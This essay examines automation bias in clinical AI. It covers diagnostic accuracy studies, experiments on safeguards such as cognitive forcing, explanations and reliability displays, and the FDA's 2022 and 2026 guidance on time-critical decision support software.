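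The hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the test worked. The physician or AI starts with a short summary of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers, and makes up plausible results for tests the original doctors never ordered. A diagnosis counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

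Another 2026 study, of an OpenAI model, found a smaller gap. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The epocrates article *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) suggests that a second opinion from AI may be especially useful early in a patient's care, when information is limited. Uncertainty is greatest then too, so a doctor who relies more on good software in unclear cases may be using it well.

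The published accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of who is likely to be right when a doctor and an AI disagree. Suppose that their errors are independent and that they never give the same wrong diagnosis. For every 100 cases, the results would be:

| | Both right | Only the AI right | Only the doctor right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI, hard cases (83% and 36%) | 30 | 53 | 6 | 11 |
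| Microsoft AI, emergency cases (80% and 47%) | 38 | 42 | 9 | 11 |
| Semafor, emergency cases (67% and 55%) | 37 | 30 | 18 | 15 |

On the hard cases, the AI is almost nine times as likely as the doctor to be the one who is right, compared with only about 1.7 times in the study of the OpenAI model. Deferring to the AI without further thought is therefore a much better policy on the hard cases than in that study.

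The doctor's and the AI's errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the same cases are hard for both, there are fewer in which only one of them is right, and the AI is even more likely to be the one that is right. If the doctor tends to succeed where the AI fails, perhaps by noticing something that is not in the record, the AI's advantage is smaller. But even if the doctor were right in all 17 hard cases that the AI got wrong, the AI alone would be right in 64, so it would still be more likely to be right when they disagreed.

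A doctor who always defers to the AI would make 17 errors in 100 hard cases instead of 64. Under the independence assumption, six of those 17 would be negative consultations. That 6% rate is similar to the rates in the older studies of decision support, but here deferring would prevent 53 errors and cause six. The rate of negative consultations alone therefore cannot show whether doctors rely on an AI too much.

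It takes considerable skill to improve on an AI that is right in 83 of 100 cases by overruling it. If a doctor rejects half of its 17 wrong answers and correctly diagnoses 36% of those rejected cases, that gains about three cases. Replacing just four of the 83 right answers with wrong ones would more than cancel the gain. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram study rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions, which would be about 17 out of 83.

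### How far the Microsoft figures apply

Microsoft's comparison probably exaggerates the case for deferring to AI in a hospital. Park (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, repeats a criticism from TechCrunch that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases this difficult, while the physicians in the study were generalists. If a team of specialists could diagnose 70% of these cases, the AI would be only about twice as likely as the team to be right when they disagreed.

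According to Park, physicians without reference materials were right 22% of the time, so being able to search raised accuracy by 14 points. Doctors who could also consult a colleague and examine the patient might do better still. The simulation did not measure what happened to patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

Doctors would also need to know how good an AI is on the kind of case in front of them, since the older mammogram software did far worse on harder cancers than on easier ones. Microsoft's figures are informative because they come from hard cases, but we can infer little from them about how an AI would do in an ordinary clinic, where many patients have nothing seriously wrong and a false diagnosis of a rare disease could do a lot of harm.

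The comparison is also between doctors and an AI, and does not test doctors who use one. The radiologists in Agarwal's study did not become more accurate on average when they saw predictions from an AI that outperformed most of them. Doctors given an 83% accurate system will therefore not necessarily be right 83% of the time.

### As the remaining errors become rarer

On the hard cases, under the same assumptions, the doctor and the AI would disagree in about 70 out of 100, and the AI would be wrong in 17 of those, or about one in four. A doctor who switched to their own diagnosis whenever they disagreed would usually make things worse. But the disagreement would often justify a blood test or scan that could tell the two diagnoses apart, particularly if one of them needed urgent treatment.

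This becomes less efficient as the AI improves. Suppose its accuracy rises to 95% while the doctor's stays at 36%. They would still disagree in about 66 of 100 cases, mostly because the doctor was wrong, but the AI would be wrong in only five of them, or one in 13. At 99%, it would be wrong in about one disagreement in 64. The AI's mistakes would become harder to find among the doctor's, and most of the extra tests would only confirm the AI's answer.

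The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise. Developers can correct obvious mistakes more easily than subtle ones, and doctors get less practice at finding rare mistakes. People may check less as they get used to an AI. In Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments, participants accepted more of the wrong answers later in the assisted phase than earlier, although fatigue could also explain this.

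Doctors could therefore follow a larger share of an AI's wrong advice while over-reliance does less damage in total. If an AI is wrong in 17 of 100 cases and doctors follow 50% of its wrong answers, they follow wrong advice in 8.5 cases. If a later version is wrong in only five of 100 cases and doctors follow 80% of its wrong answers, they do so in four. Patients could still be worse off if the remaining errors were much more dangerous than the ones developers had fixed.

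Doctors are most likely to catch an AI's errors when they have information it lacks. A generalist may be unable to judge whether the AI chose correctly between two rare diseases, but can notice that it is wrong about which drug the patient takes or that it missed a symptom nobody entered in the record. Checking the facts behind the advice takes much less expertise than repeating the diagnosis, and is useful even when the AI is better at diagnosis than the doctor.

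## Safeguards tested in experiments

A safeguard against automation bias has to make people reject more wrong advice without making them reject much more of the right advice. Many of the designs researchers have tested do only one of these, or change how much people rely on the advice without making them better at judging it. Safeguards also take time, in some cases while the patient is waiting.

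### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes users think before they can accept advice. Doctors already use similar devices, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, in which a team pauses to reconsider. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing on AI advice with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

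Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. The results for picking the ingredient were:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
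| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong about a meal, people using it with forcing still did much worse than people without AI. Forcing made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. That drop may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would improve overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

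The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show whether a pause works as well as committing to an answer. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. The reduction in over-reliance was clearest among people who said they enjoyed demanding thought and was not significant among the rest.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether it matters when physicians see an AI's advice. In the experiment, 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs, assisted by an AI that was right about 79% of the time. One group gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while the other saw the AI's diagnosis first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

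Physicians did seem to defer more when the AI went first. Xu and colleagues called physicians deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. Among those who received written explanations from a language model, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. But this is a crude measure, because physicians working alone were right only 11.5% of the time and each saw only two or three cases where the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI would have missed all of those cases about three-quarters of the time, and would then have counted as deferential.

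Answering first can also make people cling to their answer. Campagner et al. (2026) analysed about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies and found both this self-anchoring and automation bias. Romeo and Conti describe a diagnostic study in which doctors who answered first either held on to their own view or came to trust the AI too much, depending on whether the AI had agreed with them. Clinging to a first answer is harmful when the AI is far more accurate than the doctor.

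The time a safeguard adds depends mostly on how often the software interrupts. A 30-second wait for each of 60 alerts would take half an hour out of a shift. Recording a diagnosis takes less time if the doctor has already formed one, and the doctor can do it while already waiting for something else.

### Explanations

Designers often add explanations to AI advice in the hope that people will notice when its reasoning is wrong. Romeo and Conti conclude in their review that explanations are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. In one experiment they cover, complex explanations added to people's mental load. In another, very simple explanations made people more vulnerable to wrong advice, and in a third, a choice of formats did not help people detect wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes that explanations change how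 much weight clinicians give AI advice without necessarily helping them tell whether it is correct.

Xu's group measured both effects in a second experiment, in which 623 members of the public each looked at 12 images of moles and judged whether each mole was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was correct on 10 of the 12 images.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
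|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation by a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was usually right, the explanation produced the largest overall gain in accuracy, 7.7 percentage points versus 4.8 for the confidence score alone. At these rates, the explanation would do worse than the confidence score only if the AI were wrong more than about 42% of the time. Such explanations can therefore raise average accuracy while making over-reliance worse.

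The physicians appeared much less vulnerable. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians were more likely to recognise the AI's mistakes. Wrong AI diagnoses left the physicians' accuracy almost unchanged, but this is weak evidence of resistance. Their accuracy was only 11.5% to begin with, and a physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis gets the same score. The comparison with 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more in the same task, is better evidence that expertise helps.

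Some explanations of AI advice save time, but not always by making the advice easier to check. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* gives further results from the chest X-ray experiment publicised by the RSNA. When the AI's advice was correct, physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with explanations based on features of the particular X-ray and 85.3% with more general explanations. The image-based explanations also led physicians to trust the AI sooner, whether or not it was right. In an emergency, that would speed up both good and bad decisions.

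An explanation also cannot easily reveal what a program has left out. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 doctors, nurses and other health professionals whether to admit fictional cancer patients who had COVID-19. Their program assessed only the severity of COVID-19, so it ignored emergencies related to cancer treatment and wrongly recommended discharging two of the ten patients.

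The explanation showed which facts had influenced the recommendation and how the patient compared with earlier patients. It did not significantly change participants' trust in the program or understanding of it. Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations reduced automation bias in some respects but increased over-reliance for some participants. Only one of the two wrong recommendations came with an explanation, so differences between the two patients could account for some of these effects. A plain warning that the program did not consider complications of chemotherapy might have been more useful.

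### Facts in place of commands

A program can show the doctor what it has found instead of what to do. For example, a sepsis program could display a falling blood pressure and a rising lactate level instead of an instruction to give antibiotics. The main test of this safeguard is the icing experiment in which wrong information did more harm as a command than as a description of the problem. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, the paper on that experiment, also reports that pilots given wrong information did worse than pilots with no aid.

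Support that gives facts about the patient instead of a command would probably remain usable in an emergency, because the doctor needs the facts anyway and can read a few numbers in seconds. But the doctor then has to work out the response. An experienced emergency doctor can do this quickly, while a junior doctor alone at night may need the command. The description can also be wrong. "Probable infection" is a computer's conclusion even if it doesn't tell anyone to act, so the doctor should be able to see the measurements behind it.

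### Telling people how reliable the advice is

A program that is right 90% of the time overall may be right in 98% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. A doctor can't tell from the overall figure which suggestions to check. Showing the doctor the program's confidence in each answer, or its record on similar cases, could make that possible.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, compared two kinds of information about a decision aid's performance in a flight simulator. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence in its own performance.

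Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls, in which the wings lose lift. They were also more likely to reverse a first response to the ice that was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is the most encouraging result for urgent medicine, because the participants were professionals doing a demanding task and checking the display took them little time. However, a pilot can see within moments whether a response is working, while a doctor may have to wait hours to see whether a drug has helped and cannot take back a dose.

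The evidence on similar past cases comes from a very different group. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited 272 US adults (average age 37) online. Participants used details such as age, education and job to guess whether people in a census survey earned more or less than $80,000 a year. After ten practice guesses, they made 40 more, and learned after each one whether they were right.

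One group had no AI. The other four saw suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time, and three of these groups also saw something about its reliability:

- its overall accuracy of 80%
- its confidence in each suggestion
- its accuracy for similar people, along with the overall figure

To calculate accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to predict the AI's mistakes. This model sorted people into similar groups, and the display showed the share of each group that the AI had classified correctly. In a hospital, the equivalent would be to tell a doctor that a program had correctly read 70% of past scans in which the patient had moved.

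The AI made eight mistakes in the 40 guesses. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the confidence and similar-case figures were suitably low for four of the mistakes and misleadingly high for the other four. The accuracy scores in the table below are the published averages. The other columns are rough estimates from the published statistical models, for a 37-year-old who got 7.5 out of ten in practice.

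| Information shown | Accuracy | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice, low-reliability cases | Followed wrong advice, high-reliability cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Advice only | 79.0% | 92% | 63% | 84% |
| Advice and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 94% | 70% | 88% |
| Advice and confidence | 82.5% | 96% | 51% | 94% |
| Advice and similar cases | 81.5% | 96% | 49% | 91% |

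Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. They also did slightly better than the AI would have alone, which is unusual in these experiments. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, although the estimate is compatible with a gain of up to about five points.

The displays helped mostly by reducing under-reliance, as people rejected fewer correct suggestions. Over-reliance on the eight mistakes hardly changed overall, because the figures made people more sceptical of four and more trusting of the other four.

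*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, Behzad, Gurney et al., 2026) applies these results to physicians. The original results do not support its claim that information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. When the displayed figures were misleadingly high, the odds of following wrong advice were about 1.9 times as high with similar-case information as with the advice alone, and 2.8 times as high with confidence scores. Similar-case information may have done less harm than confidence scores, but the difference was not significant.

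Whether such a display reduces over-reliance depends on how many of the program's mistakes it catches. In the table, similar-case figures reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 14 points when they were low and raised it by seven when they were high. If s is the share of mistakes that come with a low figure, the display breaks even when

14s = 7(1 − s)

which gives an s of one-third. For confidence scores, the break-even point is about 45%. A hospital could calculate s from past cases before showing the figures to anyone.

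Doctors may respond differently from people guessing incomes, because they know more about the task but rarely find out within seconds whether they were right. Participants with better information did not report understanding the AI better, and Wang suggests that people learn how far to trust an AI through exposure to it rather than from explanations. If so, the immediate feedback may have been essential.

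Doctors can read a single reliability figure in a second or two, so this information suits emergencies well. Most of the work is in calculating the figure beforehand. If a program was right in 16 of 20 similar cases, its true accuracy on such cases could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. A hospital would need hundreds of cases of each kind for a precise figure, and it might have few of the unusual cases for which doctors most need one.

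### Holding users accountable

After the early simulator studies, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues proposed accountability as a remedy in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But the professional pilots tested by Mosier and colleagues did no better when the researchers made them accountable. Extra pressure may have added little because the pilots already felt responsible, as doctors probably do.

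Romeo and Conti describe an experiment on staff selection in which telling people that the AI could make mistakes led them to check its recommendations more thoroughly, but emphasising their responsibility did not.

Holding doctors accountable adds no delay during an emergency, but the effect may depend on what they are held accountable for. A stroke team judged mainly on speed, for example, has a reason to accept the software's answer quickly.

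### Training and planted errors

General knowledge of AI does not seem to reliably protect against automation bias. The AI-trained physicians in Qazi's trial still did much worse with flawed advice. In another experiment that Romeo and Conti review, people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more often than those with little or extensive knowledge, apparently because they overestimated their understanding.

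Medical knowledge looks more useful. In a study of 210 doctors and nurses who assessed wounds with AI support, those with training in wound care were less likely to agree with false recommendations. They may also have differed in other ways, but a separate experiment found that giving non-experts knowledge of the subject reduced their reliance on wrong advice.

Trainers can also deliberately include wrong suggestions from the software in practice cases and reveal the mistakes after trainees have worked through them. A related experiment in the review varied whether people first saw a system's strengths or its weaknesses. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than those who saw its weaknesses first, but the latter group underestimated what the system could do.

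Planted errors should resemble the program's real mistakes and be mixed with enough correct advice that trainees don't dismiss all of it. They are better for teaching than for grading, because a doctor who accepts three of ten planted errors could have a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Training takes hours in advance but no time at the bedside. Noticing that an AI makes mistakes may not be enough, since most people in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments noticed and still adopted its errors. Teaching doctors where a program fails, such as in a particular artery, would probably help more than reminding them that it can fail.

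### Monitoring overrides and outcomes

A hospital can also look for over-reliance after installing a program. In *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications*, Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues (2024) used a bowtie diagram, which links the causes of a hazard to its consequences and places a barrier on each path. They propose measures for the design stage and for after a program is in use, and call for quantitative tests of both.

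The override rate, or how often doctors reject the software's recommendations, is the easiest thing to count, but it can mislead. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and doctors override 30 of the wrong ones and 40 of the right ones, for an override rate of 7%. If the rate falls to 4% the next year, the program may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking.

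Reviewing the overrides would also miss every commission error, because those are among the 930 recommendations that doctors accepted. Only 20 of the 930 were wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two errors. A hospital could find more by reviewing cases in which a later test or the patient's outcome contradicted the advice. To find omission errors, it would have to check patients for whom the software raised no alert.

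The records should include how busy the department was and whether the doctor opened the underlying evidence, which the prescribing experiment showed is easy to log. The hospital could then compare how often doctors accepted wrong advice at busy and quiet times. Monitoring takes none of the treating doctor's time, but staff must review cases, and it helps only later patients.

### A suspected stroke and a routine referral

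Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital unable to speak and with a weak right arm. If a clot is blocking an artery in her brain, doctors may be able to dissolve or remove it, and the sooner they do, the more of her brain they can save. Software analyses her scan and detects no blockage. Elsewhere, a general practitioner sees a man with a changing mole, and a program suggests a routine referral instead of an urgent one. This doctor can take ten minutes to decide, or return to the decision later that day.

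Case-specific reliability information is the most useful thing the software could show the stroke team. In the evaluation described earlier, stroke software detected 69.2% of blockages in the second segment of a major brain artery. Suppose the doctor judges from the woman's symptoms that there is a 30% chance of a blockage there, and that the software raises false alarms in 5% of patients without one. After a report of no blockage, the chance is still

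(0.3 × 0.31) / (0.3 × 0.31 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 12%

That is high enough to justify looking at the scan again. A note under the result that the software misses about three in ten blockages in this segment would take seconds to read. An explanation would help less, because a heatmap has nothing to highlight when the software has found nothing.

The doctor could also note the suspected location of the clot while the scanner is running, which would record a judgement first without delaying treatment. But the software should show a positive result even if no one has typed an answer, because the team needs to start preparing at once.

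| Safeguard | Suspected stroke | Routine referral |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | Only during time spent waiting for the scan | Before the program shows its suggestion |
| Enforced 30-second wait | Unsuitable | Affordable, at ten minutes for 20 referrals |
| Written explanation | Too slow to check | Possible, but it may persuade more than it informs |
| Facts in place of a command | The scan, and which arteries the software examined | Earlier photographs and the patient's history |
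| Reliability information | One line, worked out in advance | The same, with similar past cases to look through |
| Training and monitoring | Before the patient arrives | Before, with time to consult a colleague too |

The stroke team also needs to decide in advance what happens when the examination and the software's result conflict. For example, a specialist could be on call to read the scan immediately whenever a patient has severe symptoms and the software reports no blockage. This would add delay only in those cases, and a tired doctor would not have to decide at 3 a.m. whether the doubt justified waking a specialist.

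The general practitioner can rely more on correcting a mistake later. If the mole looks worrying but the program rates it as low risk, the doctor can send a photograph to a dermatologist that afternoon and change the referral the next day.

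## The US rule for time-critical software

The stroke software and the mole program in the last two examples would probably both count as medical devices under US law. The stroke software analyses a scan, the mole program probably analyses a photograph, and a program that analyses medical images is a device however long the doctor has to decide. Urgency does matter for programs that work from ordinary facts in the patient's record, such as symptoms, diagnoses and blood test results.

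### The four criteria

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it interprets the exclusion in guidance that does not bind developers or the agency itself. A program qualifies only if it meets all four criteria:

1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
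2. The developer intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. The developer intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. The developer intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

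The first two criteria concern the data. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. The AI programs in the experiments with mammograms, chest X-rays and tumour cells would also fail on these criteria. Programs that advise patients fail the third criterion, which covers only advice to professionals.

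Alerts about drug interactions and allergies can meet all four criteria. Yet some of the clearest evidence of automation bias comes from similar alerts. The students in Lyell's prescribing experiment could have checked every drug, but rarely checked the ones the software had not flagged. The fourth criterion requires only that doctors be able to check the advice, so software can meet it even if doctors rarely do.

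A program that fails any of the criteria remains a medical device. Its developer can still sell it but must follow the rules for devices, which for some devices include getting the agency's clearance or approval first. Congress also let the government regulate a program that meets all four criteria if, after notice and a period for comment, it issues an order finding that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

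### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published final guidance on the criteria in September 2022 and replaced it on 6 January 2026. Innolitics' *FDA guidance clinical decision support software* reproduces the 2022 version, in which the agency discussed automation bias mainly under Criterion 3. It reasoned that software for an urgent decision effectively directs doctors rather than just supporting them, because they have too little time to consider anything else. In the 2026 version, the agency discusses automation bias and urgency under Criterion 4.

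| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Time-critical software | Fails Criteria 3 and 4 | Fails Criterion 4 |
| Automation bias | Discussed under Criterion 3 | Discussed under Criterion 4 |
| One specific recommendation | Fails Criterion 3 | No enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a disease | Fails Criterion 3 | No enforcement in some cases, such as long-term cardiovascular risk |

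Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach to time-critical software is unchanged. Such software failed two criteria under the 2022 version and now fails one, but failing one is enough to make it a device. Covington describes the limit on time-critical software as an addition to Criterion 4, but the 2022 version already had a nearly identical sentence there.

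The new reasoning is easier to defend, though. King & Spalding objected in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) that the agency had added conditions to Criterion 3 that appear nowhere in the statute. Urgency does not change whether something is a recommendation. Criterion 4 does not mention time either, but a doctor needs some time to review the basis for a recommendation.

The 6 January version still excluded time-critical software in a passage under Criterion 3. The National Law Review suggested that this might be an oversight, and the FDA deleted the wording in a corrected version on 29 January. The corrected guidance still describes several urgent programs as failing "Criterion 3 or 4". This is not necessarily an oversight, because most of those programs also give a specific diagnosis or instruction, which is a separate reason to fail Criterion 3.

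The FDA's policy on software that gives a single recommendation changed more. Under the 2022 guidance, a program that named one diagnosis or treatment was a device, while one that listed several options could be exempt. This gave developers a reason to add unnecessary options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria for exemption.

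Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) treats such programs as exempt from the definition of a device, but the FDA has promised less. It still interprets Criterion 3 as excluding specific directives, and has said only that it will not enforce the device rules for some programs that give them. The National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. One example in the guidance is a program that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", so the change seems to be meant for clear cases. It does not help time-critical software, which still fails Criterion 4.

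### Where the line falls

To show which single recommendations it will leave alone, the FDA pairs programs it does not intend to regulate with similar ones that it does. In three of the pairs, urgency makes the difference:

| No enforcement | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
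| Recommends either conservative treatment or a surgical referral for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment |
| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

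The back pain examples fit the agency's reasoning well. A doctor treating chronic pain can read the guidelines behind a recommendation and discuss them with the patient. After a car crash, a patient may have a spinal injury that needs immediate surgery, and reading the guidelines would take too long.

The cardiovascular examples fit less well. The program uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test result, and the regulated version differs only in how far ahead it predicts. Cooley interprets the guidance as covering recommendations that need a response within 24 hours, but the example concerns when the heart attack might happen, not how long the doctor has to respond. The doctor might have an hour, which is enough time to check those four inputs.

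A stronger reason for treating the two versions differently is that mistakes about long-term risk are easier to correct. If a program wrongly rates a patient's ten-year risk as low, the doctor can revise the figure at the next check-up. But a patient whose risk for the next day is wrongly rated as low may go home and die before the doctor can correct the mistake. This would justify stricter regulation of the 24-hour program even if doctors had time to review its advice and were no more inclined to over-rely on it than on the ten-year program. The guidance, however, bases the rule on the time to review rather than on whether a mistake can be corrected.

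Covington notes that the agency has still not defined "time-critical", and its other examples do not make the boundary much clearer. A program counts as time-critical if it uses daily readings of heart rate and blood pressure to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need hospital care, but not if it suggests intravenous fluids based on a hospital patient's daily blood tests. A program is a device if it assesses whether a patient has been poisoned by the heart drug digoxin and recommends the antidote. But a program can be exempt if it warns a doctor prescribing digoxin that the patient's potassium is low, which makes the drug more dangerous.

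High stakes alone do not make a program a device. The FDA gives the example of software that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer. Although a wrong choice could be fatal, the software can be exempt if the decision is not urgent and the doctor can see the studies behind the ranking. In its rule, the FDA therefore assumes that urgency makes it harder for doctors to check the software's advice. It makes no similar assumption about high stakes, for which the experimental evidence is even more mixed.

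The rule also depends on the decision the developer intends the software to support, not on how busy the doctor is. Software that lists tests and treatments for pneumonia can be exempt, and the agency expects users of exempt software to have enough time to understand the basis of its advice. But an emergency doctor with a full waiting room may glance at the list for ten seconds, and regulating only software for urgent decisions doesn't address time pressure caused by workload.

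### The paper behind the claim

In its 2026 guidance, the FDA states that in "situations that require urgent action, automation bias increases", because the user does not have enough time to consider other information. The FDA cites one source for this, M. L. Cummings's 2004 conference paper *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

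The paper's experiment concerned missile retargeting, in which an operator redirects a missile in flight to a new target. Cummings varied whether the computer recommended an answer and whether the recommendation was right, but not how much time people had. The experiment can therefore show how wrong advice affects people in an urgent task, but not whether the effect would be smaller if they had more time.

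To test the agency's claim, an experiment would need four groups. Suppose that the error rates were:

| | No advice | Wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Unhurried | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

In this example, hurried people make more errors, and wrong advice misleads people, but urgency does not increase automation bias. The agency claims that the difference in the first row is larger than the difference in the second. Cummings's experiment could estimate only the first row. If the unhurried groups had error rates of 10% and 15%, the first row would be the same and the claim would be true.

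The experiment is more relevant to another claim in the 2022 guidance, that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer than when it gives a list of options or complete information. The experiment compared people who received a recommendation with people who did not, which is fairly close to a test of that claim. The agency dropped the claim in 2026 when it relaxed its position on single recommendations, but kept the paper as its source on urgency.

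The agency could now cite experiments that do vary the time available, which are better evidence than the 2004 paper. But their results conflict, so they support only the weaker claim that urgency sometimes increases automation bias.

### Objections to the rule

In February 2023, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the agency to withdraw the 2022 guidance. The coalition argued that a program should be exempt if it is "suitably transparent", meaning that doctors can see how it reached its recommendation and draw their own conclusions (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*). If a doctor with that information still makes a mistake, the coalition considers it a matter for state medical boards.

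According to MedTech Dive, the group also asked the agency to allow single recommendations and to stop treating every program for time-critical decisions as a device. The 2026 guidance partly granted the first request but not the second. But some companies, including Bayesian Health, which makes software for detecting sepsis, had welcomed the clarity of the 2022 version.

Critics have also questioned the agency's evidence. According to a blog post by the company Enzyme, the coalition complained that a 2019 draft had not mentioned automation bias and that the agency had found no evidence that existing programs had a poor safety record. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on clinical decision support* (2024), Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician, asked what evidence on automation bias the agency had reviewed and whether it had any reports of harm to patients. He also complained that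 the agency had expanded its authority without showing that the programs were likely to have serious health consequences. The guidance published almost two years later contained no additional source on automation bias.

A lack of reported harm is weak evidence that the programs are safe. If a doctor follows wrong advice and the patient gets worse, the record may show only that the doctor made a poor decision. Someone would have to work out what the software displayed, and what the doctor would have done without it, before reporting the case as automation bias. But the difficulty of identifying such cases is not evidence that the programs cause harm, and the agency had more than three years between the two versions to look for that evidence.

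Cooley objects that the 2004 paper predates the widespread use of smartphones and that physicians routinely make time-sensitive decisions. A bigger problem is that the paper did not test the effect of time. Its age matters less, because people may have become better at judging computers since 2004 or more used to obeying them, and neither would make the original result wrong.

The point about physicians' experience is better but incomplete. Emergency doctors are practised at making quick decisions about patients, but checking a program's reasoning is a different task. A doctor who can recognise a heart attack in seconds may be unable to tell in that time why the software gave a different answer. But a doctor who has already reached a diagnosis may not need to know the program's reasoning, because the advice is only one more piece of evidence. Criterion 4 is supposed to prevent doctors from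 relying primarily on the software, and this doctor is not doing so.

### Too little time to review

The rule does not depend on the claim about automation bias, because the FDA also argues in the same guidance that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. The law exempts only software that enables such a review. If the review takes five minutes and the doctor has one, the software does not enable it, whether or not the doctor accepts the advice.

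This argument is much stronger than the one about bias, and it would hold even if an experiment showed that hurried doctors rely on software less. It also gives the rule a sensible purpose, which is to ensure that someone else has checked the program beforehand when the doctor cannot check its advice in time.

The coalition holds that a program enables a review if it makes the information available, while the agency holds that the doctor must also have a realistic chance to use it. The agency's interpretation seems closer to Congress's stated purpose that the doctor should not rely primarily on the software, because even a full explanation doesn't help a doctor who has no time to read it.

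But the argument does not justify treating every urgent program as a device, because doctors can review some recommendations quickly. Most of what the FDA wants developers to disclose concerns the program in general, including its purpose, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. Doctors can read this before an emergency. During the emergency, they need only the facts about the patient, such as which values led to the recommendation and which were missing. An experienced doctor can take a few seconds to check an alert that depends on blood pressure, temperature and one blood test, but nobody could properly check one that combines hundreds of entries from the record, even in an hour.

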